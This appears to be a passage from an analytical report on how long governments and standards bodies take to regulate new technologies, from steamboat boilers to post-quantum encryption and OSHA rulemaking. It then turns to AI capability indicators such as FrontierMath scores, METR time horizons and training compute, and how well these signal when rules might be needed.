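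Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them as the science changed. The first major revision still took effect only in January 1979, two and a half years after the original guidelines. It relaxed the requirements for experiments with *E. coli*, none of which had caused harm by then. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA, and none became law.

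No one can show that the short lag prevented anything. Three decades of research produced no new epidemic, but that could be because the precautions worked or because there was never any danger.

### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Much of the encryption on the internet is secure because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers in any reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could, though nobody had built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the encryption standards for US federal agencies, asked cryptographers for replacements in December 2016 and published standards for the first three in August 2024.

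The standard therefore came 30 years after the paper, and 22 of those years were waiting time. It is the only standard in the table that came before the device it guards against.

Being early matters here because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. If an agency uses the old encryption in 2030 to send a message that must stay secret for ten years, a quantum computer built before 2040 would expose it. The deadline for replacing the old encryption is therefore the date the computer is built minus the number of years the messages must stay secret.

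Publishing a post-quantum encryption standard did not make anyone use it. A December 2022 federal statute required agencies to list their vulnerable systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology, one of which set deadlines for changing the encryption (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). The White House budget office then told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). NIST issued a roadmap for the change in October (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The transition deadline is 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). If agencies meet it, they will have taken seven years to apply a standard that NIST wrote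 in less than eight.

### What ended the waiting

Disasters seem to speed up rules that somebody has already drafted. The *Moselle* explosion preceded the 1838 Act, and the Grover explosion preceded the Massachusetts rules. But the *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor* also made news, and the bills that followed them failed. In Britain, an explosion killed 29 people in 1862, and Parliament did nothing about inspection for decades. Unlike in the earlier American cases, the Senate had already passed a bill before the *Moselle* exploded, at President Van Buren's urging, so the House had a text in front of it. Britain also had a text in 1881, when an explosion at Batley killed 16 people shortly after a boiler bill had received its first reading. A disaster and a draft are still not enough where an organised group opposes the text, as Britain's boiler insurers did in 1869.

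Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter's view that single disasters close to home moved legislators more than any calculation of total losses. American steamboat travel was already becoming safer per mile when Congress first regulated it.

Industries sometimes want rules. Western steamboat owners pushed for changes in the 1852 law, partly because they wanted the government to pay for inspections. Aviation leaders did much the same in 1926. According to the 2013 notes on regulatory lags, Google asked Nevada's legislators for the 2011 law that let the state test and certify self-driving cars, and then took lawmakers elsewhere for rides. Google got laws from individual states but no national rule. Such efforts often failed. In 1864 Fairbairn offered to inspect British boilers in return for a government grant, but the offer lapsed because officials lost interest. The first American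 bill on recombinant DNA, which also failed, came from Fredrickson's staff, who wanted one national rule to override local ones such as those being debated in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Nuclear energy got rules quickly because it began as a military secret. The US government built the first reactors in secret during the war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the technology under federal control before any company could sell it. But secrecy led to rules only in the country that held the secret. According to the 2013 notes, nuclear weapons are under no meaningful global control, despite early proposals for it. Military involvement without secrecy did even less to bring about rules. The Pentagon's research agency ran the 2005 race that several self-driving cars completed, and the first law on such cars came six years later, from a US state.

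An agency that already has the necessary powers can act very quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced trading halts for volatile shares 35 days after the crash of May 2010. It had held the same powers for the previous twelve years, and by late 2012 it was holding its eighth public forum on market structure in two years. Britain's factory inspectors had powers over dangerous machinery from 1844 but none over boilers, and in the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boiler explosions were the other's responsibility.

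An agency may also postpone its own rule. In 1970 the new American road safety agency gave carmakers until July 1973 to fit front seats with protection that works without any action by the passenger, such as airbags. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that the effort progressed unevenly and, according to experts, missed its goals. They cite the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who attribute this to the safety agency's power to delay its own deadlines, whereas the environmental agency needed an Act of Congress to delay its limits on exhaust fumes. Congress did postpone those limits, by about five years. Lee and colleagues think the explanation leaves out the difficulty of the technology.

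Scientists' warnings led to rules quickly for recombinant DNA but not for quantum computers. The warning about quantum computers came in 1994, and NIST, which had the authority to write a standard, took 22 years to begin. Gene editing is a closer comparison to recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* describes how researchers followed the Asilomar pattern with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, moving from private discussions to a published call for a ban on some uses and then a conference. The call came in 2015, but in November 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited.

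Rules may have come sooner where few people held a technology and a single body could set terms for nearly all of them. Nuclear energy and recombinant DNA have the shortest lags from a working device in the table, and France's boiler rule came decades before Britain's or America's. American nuclear technology had one owner, scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s could persuade the one funder that paid for most of the work, and France had two hundred engines in 1823. Fressoz makes this argument only for France, noting that being behind Britain gave the French government its opportunity. High-frequency trading doesn't fit well, because a few hundred firms did most of it under one regulator and the lag was still long. The idea is plausible, but eight technologies are too few to separate the effect of concentrated control from other causes.

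### How famous cases distort the table

The table includes only technologies whose history somebody has written, and people tend to write about technologies that exploded, frightened the public or led to a landmark law. Bartrip repeats another historian's complaint that scholars of Victorian reform study the successes more than the failures. Gross and colleagues say they chose 13 successful technologies because good data existed for them. Only two of the 13, cars and nuclear power, are in the table. Few histories of regulation mention the others, which include the video recorder, the cash card and the LED lamp. A fair sample would contain many more such products, and most of their rows would be blank or show that older rules already covered them.

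Looking only at famous cases also exaggerates the role of disasters. A list limited to disasters that led to a rule makes it seem that every disaster does. Only one of the three American steamboat explosions described above led to a rule. Britain recorded 483 boiler explosions in the 1860s alone, and no inspection law followed.

The 2013 notes have the same weakness in a smaller sample. They include unfinished lags for high-frequency trading and self-driving cars, give "~30 years" for computer hacking, and conclude that governments respond on the scale of political cycles. The hacking figure is high. The notes trace hacking to people who tricked the telephone network in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed its main computer crime law about 20 years later, in the mid-1980s. The first large police operation came in 1990, after about 25 years. The notes also predicted that no significant regulation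 of high-frequency trading would come for years, but the European Union adopted rules on it in 2014.

The notes established that three computer technologies went years without a rule of their own. From this their author inferred that an AI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities) could last five years or more without politicians gaining any real control over it. Three hand-picked cases cannot support so broad a forecast, and the table helps only a little more. Two of its ten rows, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, have a binding rule within five years of the first working device. In both, one federal body already owned or paid for most of the work.

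## How long it takes to write a standard or a rule

Technical standards usually appear two to four years after formal work on them begins. The time it takes to write binding rules varies far more, and American workplace safety rules have taken from 15 months to 19 years. Writing is the easiest stage of the lag to measure because committees and agencies keep dated records of their drafts, which sometimes also show what delayed the work.

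### ISO's seven stages

ISO and the IEC share a rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which divides a project into seven stages, each with its own document.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A committee explores a subject that may not be ready for a standard | 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 |
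| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write until they agree on a text | Committee chooses a target date |
| Committee (optional) | Committee draft | Committee members comment | Committee chooses a target date |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment | Must begin by month 30 |
| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote on the finished text | Must begin by month 36 |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO or the IEC edits and releases the text | — |

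To start a project, a committee needs a two-thirds majority of the members who vote. It also needs experts from at least four countries, or five if the committee is large. The months in the table are counted from when the project is accepted. If a project misses the limit at month 30 or month 36, head office cancels it automatically. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Time spent comparing test results between laboratories does not count toward the limits.

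A subject could take about 80 months, or nearly seven years, without breaking any of these limits. It could spend 24 months as a preliminary item, three months in the proposal ballot, 48 months in drafting and national votes, and about five more in the final vote and publication.

The formal steps also set a minimum for the total time. An earlier ISO planning chart offered tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. On both the 24-month and 36-month tracks, roughly the last 13 months were set aside for preparing the document, translating it, holding the national vote, answering comments and publishing, so choosing the faster one shortened only the drafting time. These targets were already tighter than those in a still older chart, which had three years as the default and four as the extended option.

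The new directives took effect on 5 October 2026. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a blog post by a long-standing member of the committee on information security, predicts that committees may publish less polished standards because they will run out of time to settle every comment. It also predicts that committees may avoid subjects on which agreement looks doubtful, and that a country that dislikes a project could kill it by dragging out the argument until the deadline. The post advises people to have a fairly mature draft before the clock starts. If many follow that advice, the recorded writing time will fall, but some of the work will have moved to the unrecorded period before the start.

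The best source for actual times is the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of its World Development Report 2025. It gives the average time from the request for an ISO standard to its publication, by sector. Food and agriculture is the fastest at 2.0 years, and security, safety and risk is the slowest at 3.2. Information technology takes 2.3 years, and most other sectors take 2.5 to 2.7. A legislature that sets the date a law will apply before the supporting standards exist, as the EU did with its AI Act, needs to allow at least that long for the standards to be written.

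Anyone planning around these averages probably needs to allow longer. The averages cover only standards begun in 2015 or later, and the data are from 2024, so the slowest recent projects are missing because they were still unfinished.

The World Bank also found that standards take about three days longer to write for each additional country on the committee. Security committees have about seven more countries than information technology committees, which accounts for only about 22 days of the almost eleven-month gap in their writing times. Including fewer countries would therefore save hardly any time. Standards appear three to four months sooner if the committee's secretariat is in a high-income country, perhaps because such secretariats have more staff.

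An average writing time also leaves out the subjects that a standards body never covers. Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, sets limits on how much pesticide may remain in a crop. For rice, national governments have set limits for 1,144 pesticides, and Codex has approved limits for 66.

### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. Anyone can take part, mostly by email. Its finished documents are called Requests for Comments (RFCs). The IETF keeps a public archive of the drafts, so it is easy to calculate how long each RFC took to write.

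McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, examined the drafting records of 5,707 RFCs. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020, though these figures are called averages in the paper's introduction. Perkins, a co-author of that paper, repeats the figures in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (2024) but dates the second to 2022. This is probably a mistake, since the original data end in 2020.

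Most of the slowdown may have come between 1998 and 2008. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) compares random samples of 20 RFCs each from 1998, 2008 and 2018. The median time was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018. With only 20 documents a year, the difference between 2008 and 2018 means little, but the increase from 1998 to 2008 is too large to dismiss.

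The median page count stayed about the same, so longer documents don't explain the increase. Newer RFCs cite more earlier RFCs, and the number of requirements per page rose until about 2010, but McQuistin and colleagues found that neither change was strongly related to the time taken. The number of drafts was strongly related, but this mainly confirms that people spent the extra time revising. They suggest that heavier discussion may be responsible. In 2000, about one author in twenty exchanged emails with more than 25 people in a year, and by 2015 almost a quarter did. This is weak evidence, because anything else that grew over those years would fit equally well.

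The average RFC in Huitema's 2018 sample took 1,172 days. About 80% of that time went to drafting and discussion, mostly in an IETF committee called a working group. Review by the wider IETF took about 10%, and editing took another 10%. The authors' final check of the edited text, called AUTH48 because it should last 48 hours, took 39 days on average.

The IETF and ISO seem to be about equally fast, although the IETF has a reputation for being quicker and the World Bank praises its lean, developer-driven model. Huitema counts from the first draft anybody posts, which a working group took 285 days on average to adopt. Counted from adoption, an RFC takes about 2.4 years, compared with 2.3 years for an ISO standard in information technology. The ISO figure is too low because of censoring, so the IETF may still be somewhat faster, but a sample of 20 is too small to tell.

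### When waiting improves a standard

Taking longer to write a standard can make it better. TLS 1.3, a protocol in Huitema's sample that encrypts connections to websites, took more than four years and 29 drafts. During that time, engineers built and tested several working versions, researchers checked the design mathematically, and trials on the internet exposed problems when the text was almost ready.

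Another document in the sample, which advised people to stop using two weak encryption methods, took 18 months. For most of 280 days it waited for a decision on whether to label an older document "obsolete" or "historic". Nobody was pushing for a decision, and the delay did not improve the document.

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, built a model that separates useful delay from wasteful delay. Each committee member sponsors a design. Each round, members pay to take part and try to improve their designs, and they can keep the old version if the new one is worse. The member with the best design proposes it as the standard and can offer concessions, such as cheap patent licences. If any member rejects the proposal, the committee goes on to another round.

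In this model some delay is efficient, because designs get better with each round and everyone benefits from a better standard. The committee should stop when another round would cost more than the expected improvement is worth. It stops at that point if either of two conditions holds:

- members gain nothing privately from having their own design chosen, or
- concessions work as well as cash, so that a concession that costs the winner one dollar is worth one dollar to the loser.

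Delay becomes excessive only when both conditions fail.

In a made-up example, firm A has a better design than firm B today, and having its own design chosen is worth $10 million to either firm. Another year of work would give B an even chance of overtaking A, but it would cost each firm $1 million, even after counting the benefit of a better standard. Together they would lose $2 million by waiting, so they should settle now. But B expects to gain $4 million by holding out, which is half of $10 million minus the $1 million cost. A expects to lose $6 million, so it would pay B $4 million to agree now if cash payments were possible.

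Now suppose the firms cannot use cash, and a concession that costs A $1 million is worth only $500,000 to B. A would have to give up $8 million to satisfy B, which is more than the $6 million it loses by waiting, so they wait. Standards bodies often do restrict payments between members, partly for fear of breaking competition law.

Simcoe tested the model on drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. As the internet became commercial, employees of private organisations went from about half of participants in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. He measured how much money was at stake in a working group by these employees' share of the email addresses on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

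A simple comparison would not have been enough, because commercial subjects might also be technically harder. Simcoe's solution was to use a control group. The IETF publishes some RFCs as standards and others only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with the second kind, so there is little reason to fight over it. His basic equation was

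T = α × S + β × P + τ × (P × S) + controls

where T is the number of days from the first draft to the last revision, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document, and P is the private-sector share. The coefficient β measures how much slower commercial subjects are for ordinary reasons, and τ measures the extra delay that appears only when there is something to win.

He found that each percentage-point rise in the private share added 7.8 days to a typical standard. The share rose by about 30 points, so commercialisation added around 234 days, or eight months. Standards took 774 days on average and other documents 595. The delay was largest for applications such as instant messaging, where firms had their own products to protect, and smaller for the network's basic protocols, which the IETF had settled before commercialisation. University and non-profit authors also waited three to six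 months longer, which fits the model if they had less to trade.

The estimate depends on the method. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point. When he corrected for authors who might move a contested draft off the standards track, it rose to 12.3 days. The eight months could therefore be anywhere from five to twelve, but the direction of the effect did not change.

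Conflict explains only part of the slowdown, even in Simcoe's data. Standards took 49 days longer with each later year of submission, but other documents, which gave people little to fight over, also took 31 days longer. Conflict can't easily explain the slowdown after 2001 either. The private share was already over 80% that year, so it could rise by at most another 20 points, which would add about five months at 7.8 days a point. The IETF's median writing time rose by 23 months between 2001 and 2020. Simcoe found that the effect of each point was growing over time, but it would have had to grow several times over to account for that increase.

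### Workplace safety rules in the United States

The most detailed record of how long binding rules take to write comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. OSHA calls its rules "standards", but employers must obey them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers all 58 significant rules that OSHA completed from 1981 to 2010. It measures the time from when OSHA first publicly signalled that it was working on the subject to the final rule.

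OSHA took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) to write each rule in the sample, about 54 months before it published a proposal and 39 afterwards. The slowest rule, on scaffolding at construction sites, took from July 1977 to August 1996. The fastest took 15 months and set exposure limits for more than 400 air pollutants at once. A federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk.

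GAO asked officials and outside experts why the rules take so long, and they mostly gave three reasons:

- **Procedure.** Since 1980, Congress and successive presidents have added requirements, such as White House review and cost-benefit analysis. A panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Approval for a survey of an industry takes at least a year.
- **Changing priorities.** The head of OSHA typically stays about three years, less than half the time an average rule takes. In the late 1990s, OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff on a rule about strain injuries instead of the usual five. It went from proposal to final rule in one year, while other rules waited. Congress then cancelled it.
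- **Strict courts.** Judges must find "substantial evidence" for an OSHA rule, a tougher test than most agencies face. Since a Supreme Court decision on benzene in 1980, OSHA has had to show a significant risk before it regulates. It must also show that the rule is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. That means visiting workplaces, usually by invitation of the employer.

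These are the views of people involved, not measured effects. GAO could not explain why the average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s and then fell to 91 in the 2000s. Extra procedural requirements alone don't explain this pattern well, since they remained in place after 2000.

Deadlines may speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court set a time limit for nine of the 58 rules, and these took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. But legislators may choose subjects on which work is already well advanced. In 2000, Congress gave OSHA six months to tighten its rules on needle injuries and excused it from the usual procedures. OSHA met the deadline, but it had started work two years earlier. At least three of the nine rules had similar exemptions, so the deadline was not the only thing that made them faster.

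GAO also compared OSHA with two other regulators. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a list of 187 air pollutants to control by set dates, and the agency does not have to prove first that each one is dangerous. It must review those rules at least every eight years. The Mine Safety and Health Administration regulates one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so it already knows what a rule would involve. Its rules also face an easier test in court. But GAO did not measure how long either agency takes to write a rule, and it concluded that their laws and resources were too different from OSHA's for them to be a model.

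In its first two years, OSHA was allowed to adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure, and it adopted about 200 of them. Most have not changed since, although industry bodies have updated their own versions many times. An employer who follows the latest industry standard may therefore be breaking the law, and OSHA inspectors have to decide whether to cite the firm.

### Has American rulemaking slowed down?

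Many American legal scholars believe that since the 1970s, courts, presidents and Congress have placed so many demands on agencies that writing a rule has become slow and risky. As a result, they argue, agencies write fewer rules or issue informal guidance instead. These scholars call the process ossification, a term that Thomas McGarity made popular in 1992, and Marchant's version of the pacing problem relies on it.

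Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, tested the claim that procedural requirements slow rulemaking and mostly disagreed with it. In a 2010 study of rules from across the federal government, they found that these requirements generally did not slow agencies down and may have sped them up under some conditions. In a 2012 study of Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, they found that the department kept issuing many rules, often quickly, and they judged the evidence for serious ossification to be mixed and fairly weak.

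Another law professor, Richard Pierce, replied that the Interior Department was the wrong place to test the theory of ossification. Most federal rules are minor and nobody contests them. The theory concerns the few that impose large costs, and the department writes few of those.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A typical federal rule may take a year or two, with no slowdown over time, but significant rules at OSHA, a heavily contested agency, take almost eight years on average. A new technology that threatens large industries or many people is more likely to need contested rules, so the OSHA figures are probably the better guide. But OSHA is an extreme case because courts hold its rules to a strict test, and an agency with an easier test should be faster.

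The OSHA figures don't show a steady slowdown either, and GAO says there is "no clear trend". They may exaggerate the rise from the 1980s to the 1990s, because OSHA opened in 1971. A rule it finished in 1981 could have taken ten years at most, while one from 1999 could have taken 28. The later figures may be too low because they leave out rules that were still unfinished. OSHA began work on silica dust in 1997, beryllium in 2000 and walking surfaces in 2003, and completed all three rules in 2016 and early 2017, after roughly 13 to 19 years each.

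Neither side can easily measure whether procedure discourages agencies from starting rules, because a rule that was never started has no start date and doesn't appear in anyone's data. Any such effect would lengthen the waiting time, but writing times could still look normal.

### Acting under existing powers

Some agencies have used existing powers to stop people using a product within days, even faster than the Securities and Exchange Commission acted with its trading halts. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and on 13 March the FAA grounded the model in the United States. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded most MAX 9s the next day.

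The crash in Ethiopia was the second in under five months, after one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA grounded the aircraft 135 days after the first crash. Grounding an aircraft is much quicker than fixing it, and the FAA did not let the 737 MAX fly again until November 2020.

Nuclear regulators can act almost as fast. In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down after it learned of an error in the calculations of whether their pipes would withstand an earthquake. In March 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government had the country's seven oldest reactors taken offline for three months. German courts later ruled that the order against the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given the operator a hearing first.

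OSHA also has an emergency power, but it has rarely worked. If workers face "grave danger", OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard that applies at once, without public comment. The agency then has six months to replace that standard with a permanent rule, a process that normally takes more than seven years. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned five of them, at least in part.

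The last of the nine emergency standards lowered the limit on asbestos, whose dangers were well known. OSHA estimated that six months under the standard would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found the estimate too uncertain. It also noted that OSHA expected to finish a permanent rule within a year and could enforce the existing limit more strictly in the meantime.

OSHA did not use the power again until the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2021 it issued an emergency standard for healthcare workplaces, then withdrew most of it in December because it could not finish the permanent version in time. In November 2021 it required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or regularly tested. OSHA issued that rule 57 days after President Biden announced it, and the Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later.

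The difference between the FAA and OSHA probably comes largely from who has the burden of proof. An airliner needs a certificate and a reactor needs a licence, so the regulator can withdraw permission while it investigates. Nobody needs OSHA's permission to open a workplace, so OSHA has to prove the danger before it can act. Mine safety law falls somewhere in between. The mine safety agency must also find a grave danger, but it issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court.

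OSHA can also rely on a general duty in its founding law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2008 a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a Walmart worker to death at the start of a holiday sale. No rule covered crowds, but according to GAO, OSHA cited the company the next year under the general duty, which required evidence that the industry already recognised the hazard. Officials told GAO that the general duty is hard to use when a hazard is just emerging, as is usual with a new technology.

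## Which early signs exist for AI

Several organisations test new AI models within weeks of their release, whereas nobody published monthly test scores for steam boilers. Anyone can also count AI patents, papers, chips, launches and accidents. These signs give a fairly good picture of what AI can do, and most arrive quickly, but they are much worse at predicting when a rule will follow.

### Patents and papers

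Patent counts measure the inventions that companies choose to claim, and they come late. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after it is filed. In the United States, an applicant who does not file abroad can keep it secret until the patent is granted. That delay mattered little for the older technologies that Bergeaud and colleagues studied, since the matching standard came about ten years after the patent on average. It matters a great deal for AI because the length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, the length doubles five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

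Labs do not apply for patents on much of their frontier work. A patent has to describe the invention, and a lab can hardly check whether a rival is using its training method in the rival's data centre, so secrecy often protects the work better. A falling patent count could therefore mean that progress has slowed, or that results have become too valuable to disclose.

Researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it, so papers can give much more notice. OpenAI described GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. But this notice depends on labs being willing to publish. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Acknowledgements in papers also show how people use AI, but they appear after the use, so they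 are not an early sign. For example, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is useful as an early indicator because a developer has to obtain the chips before it can train anything on them. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. About 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

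Chip sales and imports show how much computing capacity exists, but not how it is split between training models and answering users' questions. Outsiders usually have to estimate the compute used to train a particular model from its developer's hardware and the length of the training run.

Compute also doesn't reflect improvements in method. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Much of the gain probably came from the new training method and from longer computation when answering, neither of which requires a larger initial training run.

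### How FrontierMath wore out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Scores usually appear on the day a model is released or within a few weeks, often well before widespread use or harm.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, most of them kept private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. According to MindStudio, a software company, a mathematics professor said he could barely solve some of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and hoped AI would score zero. The table tracks the best-known scores.

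| Model | Released | Tier 4 score | Private problems in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model when Tier 4 launched | by July 2025 | about 5% | 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 |

The second and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the next two from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the last score in September 2026, when Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguished the best models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds that score to 98%.

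The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the problems on 12 June 2026. The new version has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones, or 97.6%. Some of the rise between March and June may be due to the new set, but scores also rose steeply within each version, from about 5% to 38% on the old one and from about 75% to 97.6% on the new one.

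OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, which raises another doubt about its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. There is therefore no sign that access inflated the score, although the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in 14 months, and it was most informative for only about eight of them, while scores rose from 13% to 88%. A benchmark cannot distinguish weak models from slightly stronger ones when scores are near zero, and it cannot measure further progress when they are near 100%. If a committee had started writing Tier 4 into a standard in July 2025 and worked at ISO's average pace for information technology, it would have published the standard in late 2027, more than a year after a model had nearly completed the test.

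Epoch also maintains a collection of unsolved problems, which cannot run out in the same way. But solutions may come next week or in ten years, so it is hard to identify a trend from them.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software that all models use and close to 100% with software adapted to it. A regulator who set a limit at 80% would need to specify which software the test must use.

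Safeguards distort scores in the other direction. When Claude Fable 5 detected a sensitive request, a filter could refuse it or pass it to an older, weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks. Some testers included the filter's effects in their scores and others tried to remove them, so the published scores did not all measure the same thing.

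### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

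where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance only on tasks of 4 hours or less. The horizon measures how hard the task is. It does not measure how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

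The horizon has grown very fast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about twelve. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By early March she had concluded that her forecasts for software were much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

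Her forecast relied partly on a doubling time that was already out of date. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but 131 days since 2023. An indicator can therefore give early warning, but forecasts that extend its long-run trend can still be wrong.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times in several ways. The doubling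 time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors matter less for the relative lag, which depends on how fast the technology advances and not on its exact level.

However, the same proportional increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart could therefore understate progress in slow periods and overstate it in fast ones.

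METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

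The same gap appears in work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while a company's tasks depend on context the model may lack. A forecast of when AI will displace some kind of work, or cause harm in it, would be far too early if it used the benchmark figure unadjusted.

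METR's evaluations can also lag behind model releases. Each takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. In May 2026, it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, although both were already on sale.

### Combined indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index stays useful longer than any one benchmark because Epoch can add new tests as old ones saturate. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the index, scored 136.6 in September 2024. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from there, it would have reached about 167 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about six months ahead of that pace.

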